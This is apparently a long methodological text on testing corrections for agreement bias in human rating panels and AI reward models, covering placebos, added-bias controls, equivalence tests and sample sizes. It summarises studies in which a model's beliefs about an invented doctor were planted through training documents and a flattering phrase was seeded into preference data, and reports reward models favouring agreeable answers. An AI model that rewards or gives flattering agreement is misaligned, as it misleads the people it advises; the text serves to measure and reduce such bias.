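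The placebo Δ should be close to zero, but views on different subjects are often correlated. If 60% of the people who want Monday opening support the charge, compared with 40% of the others, and the true Δ is 1.5 points, the placebo Δ will be 0.3 points even in a perfect test. Testers should therefore choose a placebo stance that has little correlation with the real one.

They can also keep the numbers in a brief and change the subject to one nobody takes sides on. A table of bus speeds with and without a charge becomes a table of wheat yields with and without a fertiliser. If supporters and opponents of the charge read the wheat table differently, they differ in something besides their view of the charge, such as their skill with tables.

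Testers can make another placebo without new material by shuffling the stance labels among the evaluators at random, recalculating Δ, and repeating this a thousand times. The average Δ should be zero, and the spread shows how large a Δ can arise by chance. Shuffling can also expose the false effect caused by differences in question difficulty. If testers swap first answers among evaluators within each question, most first answers to easy questions are still right, so the false effect of 19 points remains. That effect cannot be bias, because the evaluators are now paired with other people's first answers.

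The testers have to shuffle stance labels between people, not between individual ratings. Suppose 100 evaluators each rate 20 pairs of briefs. Their preference for one side varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and each person's preference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.0. Shuffling the labels between people gives placebo values of Δ with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Shuffling the label of each pair separately gives about 0.03, because it treats 100 people as if they were 2,000. A Δ of 0.1 would then look like strong evidence of bias, even though chance could easily produce it.

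Shuffling also reveals when the test of a correction cannot fail. If the testers estimate the effect from a set of ratings, subtract it from the same ratings and measure Δ again, they will always get exactly zero. They will also get exactly zero after every shuffle, although chance should make Δ vary. They can avoid this by estimating the effect on half of the evaluators and measuring Δ on the other half. But shuffling cannot show that supporters are better informed than opponents, because it removes that difference along with the difference in stance.

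Finally, the testers can invent a subject, such as a dispute over a ferry in a fictional town. Evaluators have no earlier view of it, though someone who distrusts all building projects may still be influenced by that distrust.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), reports the best-known experiment with a neutral version of a political problem. The researchers placed 1,111 American adults on a scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican and tested their *numeracy*, the ability and disposition to reason with numbers. Each person then saw a small table of results from a made-up study. Some tables compared patients who used a new skin cream with patients who did not, and others compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The numbers were always the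 same, but the researchers swapped the column headings so that the cream or the ban had helped in one version and done harm in the other.

The table was hard to read correctly. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. In cities without gun control, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Someone who compares 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, will conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and in 84% of those without it, so the data favour gun control. In the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer.

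When the table was about a skin cream, liberals and conservatives of equal numeracy did about equally well. When it was about a gun ban, people were more likely to read it correctly if the right answer suited their politics. The researchers' statistical model estimated this gap at 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 points for people with high numeracy, a difference of 20 points (±16). They concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the harder calculation mainly when the easy answer is unwelcome, a pattern they called "motivated numeracy".

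The skin cream versions rule out several ordinary explanations for the gap, such as one side being worse at reading tables. They don't show whether political loyalty or earlier belief caused it, an ambiguity that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticised in such designs. Their results were also imprecise. Among less numerate people, the estimated difference in accuracy between the two skin cream versions was 9 points, with a margin of error of 14, so the test could have missed a placebo effect of several points.

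Later studies have mostly confirmed the agreement effect but not the role of numeracy. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning in general but not the numeracy effect, though a guest author on Kahan's website questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) also found an agreement effect, but its evidence on whether numeracy changes that effect was inconclusive.

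*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) is the largest of these tests. The original researchers had suggested that earlier replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 people, after checking with one of those researchers that it was suitable. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 points more likely to read it correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the agreement effect was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 among the more numerate. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

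When the researchers also accounted for people's earlier beliefs about the policy, political identity still made a difference of 8 points, and agreement with those beliefs made a further difference of 6 points. Both are part of the prior-agreement effect.

Stagnaro and colleagues' randomisation is enough to show that there was an effect, but because they did not include a neutral table, they cannot tell whether people did better than usual on welcome results or worse than usual on unwelcome ones. This matters for choosing a correction, because a panel that misreads only unwelcome tables needs help only with those.

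### A person who does not exist

A neutral table shows what people do when they have no stake in the answer. With an invented person, testers can also create the stance themselves. Zahraei and colleagues did this with their fictional doctor to answer an objection to their other results.

In one of those results, a model gave the statement that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 a persuasiveness score of 1 out of 7, and the statement that it *cannot* a score of 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither contains any evidence. This example alone can't show whether the model favours true claims or claims it agrees with, because here they are the same claims. Someone could therefore defend the model by saying that it rewards truth, which most developers want.

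Using a fictional doctor separates the two, because there are no facts about him to know. The ratings also rule out the possibility that the documents praising or criticising him only made the model more generous or more severe in general. In that case, ratings of arguments for and against him would have risen or fallen together, but in both trained copies they moved apart.

Some of the striking examples moved by 5 or 6 points, but the average changes were much smaller. After training on praise, bare positive claims gained about 1.2 points on average, and strong arguments against the doctor lost about 1.1. After training on criticism, bare negative claims gained 1.3 points and bare positive claims lost 1.7. We can't conclude from these figures that criticism has a stronger effect, because the researchers trained the copy that saw criticism with a different method and for many more passes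 through the documents.

Their examples also show why testers need to measure the model's ratings before adding the bias. The untrained model had never read about the doctor, yet it gave 1 to the claims that he was smart and honest, and 7 to the claims that he was compassionate and educated. A tester who looked only at scores after training could mistake these differences for an effect of the documents. As an extra control, it would be useful to have the model rate a second invented person it has read nothing about, since those ratings should not change.

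Testers could do something similar with people. They could give half of the congestion panel a short article in favour of the invented town's ferry and the other half an article against it, then ask everyone to rate the same two briefs about the ferry. Because chance would decide who holds which view, supporters and opponents would not differ systematically in age, knowledge or politics. But these views would probably be weaker than people's views on a charge on their own street. The testers should tell the panel afterwards that the town is invented.

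### Adding bias to a panel's ratings

If a correction adjusts ratings after evaluators have given them, testers can easily add bias by raising the panel's ratings of congenial advice by a fixed amount. They then run the whole procedure on the altered data. They should repeat this with several amounts, as in this invented example on the 1 to 7 scale.

| Bias added to congenial ratings | Δ without the correction | Δ with the correction |
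|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Without the correction, Δ rises by 0.5 when the testers add 0.5. It rises by only 0.9 when they add 1.0, because ratings already near 7 can't rise by a full point. The correction removes nearly all of the added bias, but it leaves 0.3 points of the panel's own bias, and the rows with added bias don't show where that comes from.

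Adding a number to finished ratings can't test a correction that works before the rating, such as hiding the conclusion, because the number would remain however well the correction worked. For these corrections, testers can ask a random group of evaluators to rate as a committed campaigner for their own side would. Comparing their ratings with the other evaluators' ratings, both without the correction, shows how much bias the instruction added. If the conclusion is hidden, these evaluators can't tell which briefs to favour, so the added bias should disappear. If it remains, they are guessing the conclusion from the text, and the other evaluators can probably do the same.

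### Adding an agreeable phrase to training data

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on reward models in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. Depending on the run, the phrase went to the preferred answer in 70%, 50% or 30% of those pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. At 70%, a reward model can learn to treat the phrase as a sign of a good answer, and at 30% as a sign of a bad one. At 50%, the phrase doesn't predict which answer is preferred, so those runs are a placebo.

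The researchers' correction uses a small classifier that is trained to predict, from the reward model's internal representation of a pair of answers, which answer has the phrase. The reward model learns to predict preferences while giving the classifier as little information as possible. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better answer when the researchers had added the phrase to the worse one.

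| Pairs with the phrase | Reward model | Phrase on preferred answer 30% of the time | 50% (placebo) | 70% | Fall from 30% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ordinary | 91.0% | 84.9% | 83.1% | 7.9 |
| 20% | Corrected | 93.6% | 90.9% | 85.1% | 8.5 |
| 40% | Ordinary | 88.9% | 84.8% | 82.6% | 6.3 |
| 40% | Corrected | 93.9% | 89.1% | 88.6% | 5.3 |
| 80% | Ordinary | 90.7% | 85.3% | 79.7% | 11.0 |
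| 80% | Corrected | 92.2% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 6.0 |

The test detects the added bias, since the ordinary model's accuracy falls as the phrase becomes a stronger sign of a preferred answer. The corrected model is more accurate in every column, and Li and colleagues conclude that their correction reduces the phrase's influence.

The correction looks less effective in the last column. A reward model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy at 30%, 50% and 70%. The correction nearly halved the fall in accuracy when 80% of the pairs had the phrase, but made little difference at 40% and none at 20%. Much of its advantage seems to be greater accuracy in general, which also appeared on most of the test pairs without the phrase. The table has no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

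The placebo runs may show some overcorrection. In two of the three, the corrected model was more accurate when the worse answer began with "Yes, you are right." than on pairs without the phrase (90.3% against 86.2%, and 90.9% against 88.2%), so it may have learned to mark the phrase down. The ordinary model was slightly less accurate on pairs with the phrase in all three runs. However, a good reward model might reasonably mark the phrase down, because it is an odd way to begin an answer to someone who has not expressed an opinion.

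Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, tied the same phrase to the user's opinion. Their prompts contained a question and the user's tentative answer, which was sometimes wrong. In the training data, the phrase appeared with a probability of 80% on correct answers to users who were right, and 20% on wrong answers to users who were wrong. In the test data, the researchers varied the first probability from 80% down to 10%, so the phrase became a less reliable guide to which answer was correct.

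A reward model trained on data without the phrase served as a benchmark for performance without added bias. The ordinary reward model fell more than 15 percentage points short of this benchmark in some conditions, and at worst it was right 47% of the time, about the same as random scores. The corrected model stayed within 5 points of the benchmark throughout and was right at least 63% of the time. This is a good recovery, but it implies that the benchmark itself was right no more than about 68% of the time in the worst condition, so small reward models weren't very accurate on these questions even without the added bias.

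### Reading the controls together

The placebo and the added bias have to be read together, and before the result on the real briefs.

| Placebo | Added bias | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Δ near zero with and without the correction | Detected, then removed | The test works, so compare Δ on the real briefs with the margin |
| Δ near zero with and without the correction | Not detected | The test is too insensitive, and a Δ of zero on the real briefs means nothing |
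| Δ near zero with and without the correction | Detected but not removed | The correction fails on this form of bias |
| Δ not zero even without the correction | Any result | The test has a fault that the testers must find first |
| Δ near zero without the correction but not with it | Any result | The correction creates an effect |

If a placebo shows an effect of 0.3 without the correction, subtracting 0.3 from the result on the real briefs is justified only if the fault is equally large in both, which testers can seldom know. If they run 20 placebos and treat any result outside the usual 95% range as a fault, they should also expect about one false alarm by chance.

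The last row is the easiest to overlook, because people usually test a correction only where they expect bias. Suppose testers find an average effect of 1.0 point on the congestion briefs and subtract 1.0 from the rating of every brief that agrees with the evaluator's stated view. They then apply the same rule to briefs about museum opening hours. Evaluators have views on Monday opening but don't care enough for those views to affect their ratings, so the correction moves Δ on the museum briefs from zero to −1.0. An adviser trained on these ratings would learn to contradict people about museum hours.

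Instructions can also create or increase an effect. In 35–43% of the conditions that Zahraei and colleagues tested, telling models to judge independently of their own views made the bias worse. In a debate-judging task, asking one model to explain its reasoning increased the true side's average advantage from 0.36 points to 2.86, although both debaters' speeches had the same structure.

### Why a natural bias can survive the removal of an artificial one

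If a correction passes both controls, the testers know it can remove the bias they added, but the evaluators' own bias may take a different form. In both reward-model experiments, agreement was a fixed phrase at the start of an answer, and the researchers could give the correction exact labels for the answers that had it. A brief that flatters an opponent of the charge may contain no such phrase, and may instead open with a struggling shopkeeper, mention the traffic figures late and describe the survey in a doubtful tone. Someone has to label that brief as agreeable before the correction can adjust for it, and labelling mistakes limit how much bias it can remove.

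Li and colleagues also directly compared an artificial bias with a natural one. To create the artificial bias, they added false comparisons to a training set, each recording a preference for an answer in bold type over an identical one in plain type. These made up only 0.7% of the pairs, but the ordinary reward model scored the bold answer higher 89% of the time. The correction reduced this to 51%, close to the ideal of 50%.

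They also applied the method to answer length, a bias that nobody had added deliberately. The correlation between an answer's length and its score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. Fuller answers are often better, so part of that correlation may be legitimate and the right target isn't zero. Even so, the result for bold type alone would have led a tester to expect a much larger fall.

A bias that all evaluators share is even harder to remove. Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a method could separate quality from bias without labels by looking for what all evaluators reward. One assumption is that no bias is common to everyone, because a shared bias would be indistinguishable from quality. On the congestion panel, a preference for the charge would meet this condition because only half of the evaluators have it, but a preference for advice that agrees with the reader would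 not, because both supporters and opponents have it.

Natural bias can also come from several stages of training. Zahraei and colleagues measured the average gap between the open model Tulu-3's scores for denials of misinformation and its scores for the misinformation itself. The gap was 2.4 points after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 3.3 after training on preferences between answers, and 3.1 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The fictional doctor's reputation came from a single set of documents, so undoing its effect would not show that a correction also works on bias from preference data.

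In 88% of the failures that the researchers analysed in the same study, the model's explanation stated that a claim lacked evidence, then justified a high score by saying that the claim was generally accepted. A correction that deletes a phrase or reminds the judge to look for evidence would do little to prevent this. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, agreeing answers scored higher on 30–40% of prompts although nobody had added any bias to the reward models.

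Testers can narrow the gap by making the added bias more like the real one. Instead of inserting a phrase, they could ask supporters and opponents of the charge to rewrite neutral briefs to please their own side without changing any facts. They could then add these briefs to the training comparisons, making them win a known proportion of the time. The correction would have to detect agreement from the choice of words and examples. The final check still has to use the panel's unaltered ratings, because only those contain the bias that the developer wants to remove.

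## Collecting enough ratings to show that little bias remains

The panel's unaltered ratings come from a limited number of people and briefs, so the Δ that testers calculate will differ from the true one by chance. Before passing a correction, they have to show that the true Δ probably lies inside the margin. Finding no significant agreement effect in an ordinary significance test doesn't show that the bias has gone, though many testers would conclude that it has.

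### Why a non-significant result proves little

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are not surprising enough to reject the assumption of no effect, but they may fit a large effect just as well.

Suppose the congestion panel makes 100 comparisons between equally good briefs after a correction, and the evaluator picks the congenial brief in 56 of them (these figures, like all those for the panel below, are invented). The p-value is about 0.25, so the preference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 46% to 66%. If the true rate were 55%, more than four out of five tests with 100 comparisons would find nothing significant. With only 20 comparisons, more than nine out of ten would find nothing significant, so a developer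 who relies on this test can pass a correction more easily by collecting less data.

The mistake is common among researchers. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76–85% of such articles treated the finding as a sign of no effect, and that only 4–8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. None of the 599 stated the smallest effect that would have mattered.

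### How an equivalence test works

In an *equivalence test*, the testers instead start by assuming that the bias is at least as large as the margin, and they pass the correction only if the data reject that assumption. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explain the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests.

If the margin is a preference of 55 to 45 in either direction, one test checks whether the data rule out a true share of 55% or more for the congenial brief, and the other checks whether they rule out 45% or less. Suppose evaluators choose the congenial brief in 510 of 1,000 comparisons. A result this low would occur about 0.5% of the time if the true share were 55%, and a result this high would occur less than once in 10,000 times if it were 45%. Both chances are below 5%, so the correction passes. A correction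 that leaves too much bias has at most a 5% chance of passing, because the true share can't be above 55% and below 45% at once.

Testers can get the same answer by checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. They use 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end. Drug regulators apply a similar rule to new versions of existing medicines. Tomek and colleagues cite the standard that the 90% interval for the ratio between the two drugs must fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

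| Comparisons | Chose the congenial brief | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Conclusion for a margin of 45–55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 43–59% | No | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 51% | 48–54% | No | Inside the margin |
| 10,000 | 52% | 51–53% | Yes | Biased, but inside the margin |
| 1,000 | 60% | 57–63% | Yes | Outside the margin |

An ordinary significance test would give the same result for the top two rows, although only the results from the panel with 1,000 comparisons show that its bias is small. The test would also fail the panel with 10,000 comparisons, whose bias is real but within the limit.

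### What the debate experiment can rule out

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues shows how large an effect an inconclusive result can fail to rule out. They compared the accuracy of judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19 using the *odds ratio*, the odds that a mainstream judge is right divided by the odds that a sceptic is right. This measures the difference between two groups of people, not the prior-agreement effect, but testers would read an interval for Δ in the same way.

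After a debate, the odds ratio comparing mainstream judges' accuracy with sceptics' was 1.10, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.71. Rahman and colleagues describe the two groups' accuracy as virtually identical. Sceptics were right 69% of the time, so the interval for mainstream judges runs from 61% to 79%. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy, but also with mainstream judges being 8 points less accurate or 10 points more accurate than sceptics.

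The equivalence test fails with a margin of 5 percentage points either way. The 90% interval for the odds ratio, calculated from the published interval, is about 0.76 to 1.59, which corresponds to 63–78% accuracy for mainstream judges. To pass, the interval would have to lie between 0.80 and 1.28.

Rahman and colleagues also argue that debate made the groups more equal than a single adviser did. With a single adviser the odds ratio was 0.70 (0.42 to 1.10), in the sceptics' favour, but this was not significant either (p = 0.11). The interaction, which measures how far the odds ratio differs between the two methods, tests the claim directly. It was 1.55 (0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13), which is consistent both with no difference between the methods and with debate nearly tripling the mainstream judges' relative odds. The text says that debate "may equalize performance", which is as much as the data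 support, but the heading states it as a fact.

### How many ratings a margin requires

For paired comparisons between equally good briefs, the number needed is approximately

n = p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

where p is the share of evaluators who choose the congenial brief and m is the margin, written as a proportion. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error allowed in each one-sided test. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing when there is no bias at all. With p at one half, the formula becomes n = 2.14 / m².

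Ruling out a preference of 55 to 45 takes about 860 comparisons, and ruling out 51 to 49 takes about 21,400, or 25 times as many.

When evaluators accept or reject single briefs, testers compare two acceptance rates, and each group needs twice as many ratings as the formula gives. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that means about 1,710 ratings each of congenial and uncongenial advice if acceptance is near 50%, or about 1,100 of each if it is near 80%. The effects on right and wrong advice need separate checks, which doubles the total again.

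Even if the two belief groups were equally accurate, Rahman and colleagues would have needed about 1,440 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the groups' accuracy differed by less than 5 points. They had 232 and 216. Their sessions took about 11 minutes each, so the larger experiment would have taken the judges around 530 hours.

Showing that a bias is smaller than a given size takes about as many ratings as detecting a bias of that size. Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that detecting a 55 to 45 preference between two AI models with a 90% chance of success takes about 1,050 judgements. An equivalence test with the same chance of success needs about 1,080.

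Lee counts only comparisons in which the evaluator picked a winner, and finds that ties are most common when two answers are close in quality. Testers who pair equally good briefs should therefore expect many ties. If 40% of comparisons are ties, they need about 1,430 comparisons to get 860 decisions.

All these figures assume that the correction removed the bias completely, which is optimistic. Showing that the bias is below 55 to 45 takes about 1,700 comparisons if the true preference is still 52 to 48, and about 15,400 if it is 54 to 46. According to the notes to one online *Sample Size Calculator*, this assumption is where optimistic planning most often fails. Testers should plan for the bias they expect to remain, which they can estimate from a small pilot, and allow for error in that estimate.

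### Repeated ratings by the same people

The formula also assumes that every comparison is independent of the others. But an evaluator with a strong agreement bias will show it again and again, so her twentieth comparison adds less information than her first. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number by the *design effect*,

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of comparisons per evaluator and ρ is the correlation between comparisons made by the same person. The table applies it to the 860 comparisons needed to exclude a preference of 55 to 45, with ρ = 0.05.

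| Comparisons per evaluator | Design effect | Comparisons needed | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 860 | 860 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,030 | 206 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1,670 | 84 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 5,100 | 51 |

Even this small correlation nearly doubles the number of comparisons needed when each evaluator makes 20. With fewer than about 43 evaluators, no number of extra comparisons per evaluator would be enough.

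The same multiplier applies to acceptance rates if testers compare different people, such as supporters and opponents of the charge, so 1,710 ratings per group become about 3,340. If each evaluator rates both briefs that match her prior view and briefs that oppose it, her overall generosity cancels out, and the number of ratings needed rises only if the agreement effect varies between evaluators.

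Evaluators who share an employer, a training session or a shift can also give similar ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. They also note that nobody has measured this correlation directly among people who rate answers for RLHF. Lee found almost no correlation among Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt, but this gives little reassurance here, because users of that site seldom repeat a prompt, while a panel rates the same briefs many times.

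The briefs are a sample too. Some pairs of briefs will provoke more agreement bias than others, and testers want a result that holds for briefs they have not tried. They can allow for both kinds of repetition with a *mixed-effects model*, in which

log-odds of choosing the congenial brief = Δ + evaluator effect + brief effect

The evaluator effect is how much one person's bias differs from the average, and the brief effect is how much the bias on one pair of briefs differs from the average. The model estimates how much each effect varies and widens the interval around Δ accordingly.

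Leaving out one of these effects can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose 50 evaluators each compare the same 40 pairs of briefs, for 2,000 comparisons, and the preference for congenial briefs has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between evaluators and the same between pairs. Treating every comparison as independent gives a 90% interval of about ±1.8 points. Allowing for variation between evaluators widens it to ±2.9, and allowing for variation between pairs as well widens it to ±3.9. With a margin of 5 points, an unbiased panel would then pass only about 35% of the time, but testers who ignored the repetition would expect it to pass almost always. If 100 evaluators each compared 20 pairs from a set of 100, the chance of passing would rise to about 76% with the same number of comparisons.

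Rahman and colleagues allowed for differences between judges but not between claims, so their intervals may be too narrow as well.

Testers can run the equivalence test directly on the estimate and standard error from a mixed-effects model. In *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the researchers did this with their own models. They found no good basis for a margin in earlier research, so they used a conventional small effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Testers of a training signal have a better basis for choosing a margin, because they can work it out from the optimisation pressure.

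### Subgroups, topics and many tests

An overall Δ inside the margin can hide opposite effects in different groups, so testers also need separate results for each subject, each side, and strong and weak views. Five subjects, two sides and two strengths of view make 20 subgroups. At 860 comparisons per subgroup, testers need about 17,000 in total, before any allowance for repeated ratings.

How testers should handle the 20 subgroup tests depends on how they will use the results. If the correction passes only when all 20 subgroups pass, the risk of wrongly passing it stays at 5% or less, because any biased subgroup would have to pass its own test. However, this rule can easily reject a good correction. If the tests were independent, an unbiased panel with an 80% chance of passing each one would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising its overall chance to 80% would take about 1,750 comparisons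 per subgroup, or 35,000 in total.

If testers instead plan to keep the subjects that pass and drop the others, they risk keeping a biased subject that passed by luck. With 20 subjects whose bias is exactly as large as the margin, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.25%. This raises the number of ratings needed for each subject from 860 to about 1,670.

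Testers can collect fewer ratings per subject if they fit one mixed-effects model to all the ratings and let Δ vary by subject, because the model uses the whole dataset to estimate how widely Δ varies. But when an unusual subject has few ratings, the model pulls its estimate of Δ towards the average, which could hide a bias in that subject. Testers should therefore collect a full sample for any subject where a biased adviser would do serious harm.

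They may also save ratings by screening every subject with a small sample and collecting the remaining ratings where the bias looks largest. Lee proves that this screening makes a difference easier to detect when the difference is concentrated in a few kinds of question, and that no allocation does much better than a proportional one when the difference is spread evenly. The final estimate for the chosen subjects should use only new ratings, because a subject can look worst in a small sample partly by chance.

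### When the margin is too small to check

The allowable Δ is inversely proportional to the optimisation pressure β, so the number of ratings needed grows with the square of β. The table uses the margins that keep an adviser's agreement with its readers from rising from 50% to above 55%.

| β | Preference to exclude | Independent comparisons | With 20 per evaluator and ρ = 0.05 | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
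| 1 | 55 to 45 | 860 | 1,670 | 84 |
| 2 | 52.5 to 47.5 | 3,430 | 6,680 | 334 |
| 5 | 51 to 49 | 21,400 | 41,700 | 2,090 |
| 10 | 50.5 to 49.5 | 85,600 | 167,000 | 8,350 |

At 11 minutes each, the comparisons for β = 5 would take about 7,700 hours. A large AI company could pay for that once, but probably not for every subject and every new version of the adviser, and a city could not pay for it even once. Checking the stricter limit derived earlier for clinics' questions, a preference of 50.1 to 49.9, would take about 2.1 million independent comparisons.

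More ratings reduce only the error that comes from chance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who are concerned with distressed or overworked raters, calculate that if a tenth of the ratings come from people whose preferences have shifted by 10 percentage points, the average shifts by 1 point, however many ratings there are. That would use up the whole margin at β = 5. Slight mismatches in the quality of the briefs, or mistakes in recording people's stances, could do the same.

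The most reliable way to reduce the number of ratings needed is to train less hard, since halving β cuts the number to a quarter. Developers can also choose β based on the data they have. Suppose they have the equivalent of 2,000 independent comparisons, and 50.5% favour the congenial brief. The upper end of the 90% interval is 52.3%, which corresponds to a Δ of 0.094. If βΔ may be at most 0.20, they can train at a β of up to about 2.1. This is fair as long as they fix the rule, including the 0.20 limit, before they see the ratings.

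A developer who cares only about preventing flattery, and would accept an adviser that disagrees too often, can run just the test against the upper limit. This test needs about 620 comparisons instead of 860 to exclude a preference of 55 to 45, but it can't detect overcorrection.

The developer can also measure the reward model directly. Having it score tens of thousands of matched briefs with the reader's stance stated costs little, and the developer can then compare the margin with the gap in scores between briefs that agree with the reader and briefs that don't. This gap usefully includes any chance errors the reward model picked up from the panel, since training will amplify those too. However, testers can find only the kinds of agreement they thought to write into the briefs.

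If none of these is possible, the developer can leave the ratings on that subject out of training, as with the clinics' questions, or train on them and check the advice afterwards. Training amplifies a bias, which makes it easier to find in the advice. At β = 5, a preference of 52 to 48 raises agreement from 50% to about 60%, and a few hundred of the trained adviser's briefs would be enough to detect that increase.

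### Fixing the analysis beforehand

Testers who choose their analysis after seeing the ratings can nearly always find a version in which Δ fits within the margin. Such choices arise easily. Rahman and colleagues adjusted for judges' politics in their single-adviser model, but for whether judges live in a city, a suburb or the countryside in their debate model, partly because a stepwise procedure selected those variables from the data. Part of the difference between the odds ratios of 0.70 and 1.10 could therefore be due to the different adjustments.

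Before collecting ratings, the testers should write down:

- the margin, its unit and the β it assumes
- the number of evaluators, briefs and ratings, with the calculation behind them
- the model, including the evaluator and brief effects and any other variables
- how they will treat ties, unfinished work and careless evaluators
- the subgroups they will test, and whether all of them have to pass
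- when they will stop collecting

The last item matters because a biased panel gets several chances to pass if testers check the interval repeatedly and stop as soon as it fits inside the margin. When a correction leaves a bias equal to the margin, five evenly spaced checks raise the risk of wrongly passing it from 5% to about 13%. Testers who want to check early can use a stricter threshold at each check.

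Researchers already register plans like this for equivalence tests. For *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, for example, researchers registered a margin of ±0.15 for a correlation and used it to calculate how many participants they needed. A plan may still have to change once the data arrive. Murphy and colleagues departed from theirs in five places and listed each change with its reason. A tester who changes the margin should collect new ratings, because the old ones no longer provide an independent test.

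## Comparing correction methods on the same items

Developers can usually choose among several corrections, but separate tests can't show which is best because the briefs and evaluators differ between tests. Applying every method to the same briefs avoids this problem. It lets testers compare how much of the agreement effect remains after each correction, and check whether the methods prefer the same brief when nobody knows the right answer.

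### What agreement between methods shows

Suppose the congestion panel rates one brief for the charge and one against it, and the testers correct the ratings in three ways. Hiding the conclusions puts the brief for the charge 0.5 points ahead, adjusting for stated views puts it 0.4 ahead, and joint judgement by supporters and opponents puts it 0.6 ahead (these figures are invented, like all those for the panel below). Each method depends on a different assumption:

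- Hiding the conclusion works only if evaluators can't guess it.
- Adjustment works only if evaluators report their views accurately.
- Joint judgement works only if neither side simply gives way.

If the three methods had failed for unrelated reasons, they would be unlikely to give nearly the same answer, so their agreement is evidence that the brief for the charge really is about half a point better.

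If joint judgement instead put the brief against the charge 0.3 points ahead, and chance could not explain the difference, the three methods could not all be right about which brief is better, but the comparison alone wouldn't show which one was wrong. In *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020) suggest trusting a result from their own correction more when it matches the ordinary average, and gathering more information when it doesn't. Here the testers could use known-answer items to see which method's ratings match the known answers.

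The methods can agree with each other and still all miss the same bias. If everyone on the panel drives to work, they may all underrate evidence about buses, and none of the three methods would correct for that. The testers may also have asked about the wrong stance. If owning a van affects ratings more than opinions about the charge do, a Δ calculated from those opinions will miss most of the bias, whichever method is used.

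Methods that adjust the same ratings share the chance errors in those ratings. Two statistical adjustments of the same 500 ratings will probably agree closely even if the ratings are unrepresentative.

### Running the comparison

Statistical adjustments can reuse the uncorrected ratings, so they add little to the cost. A method that changes what evaluators see or do needs its own randomly chosen group, and all the groups should rate the same briefs in the same weeks. Each evaluator should use only one method, because someone who has practised considering the opposite may keep doing it when using another.

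The testers then fill in one row for each method. The first row here repeats the acceptance rates used earlier for a panel with no correction. Effects and discrimination are in percentage points.

| Method | Effect, right advice | Effect, wrong advice | Discrimination, congenial | Discrimination, uncongenial | Placebo effect | Hours per 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +20 | +40 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
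| Hidden conclusion | +3 | +4 | 36 | 37 | 0 | 130 |
| Adjustment for stated views | +6 | +12 | 37 | 43 | −8 | 105 |
| Joint judgement | −4 | −6 | 34 | 32 | +1 | 450 |

With a margin of 5 points in either direction, hiding the conclusion is the only method that passes, provided that the confidence intervals also fit inside the margin. However, it makes evaluators worse at telling right from wrong advice when they disagree with it. Adjustment keeps more of that ability, but it leaves too much bias on wrong advice and creates an effect on the placebo briefs about museum hours. Joint judgement is slightly biased against congenial advice and costs the most.

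Picking the method with the smallest estimated effect also introduces an error, because that estimate is likely to be too low. Suppose that five methods all leave a true effect of 4 points, and that each measurement has a standard error of 2. The smallest of the five estimates will average about 1.7, less than half the true effect. The testers should measure the chosen method again with new ratings.

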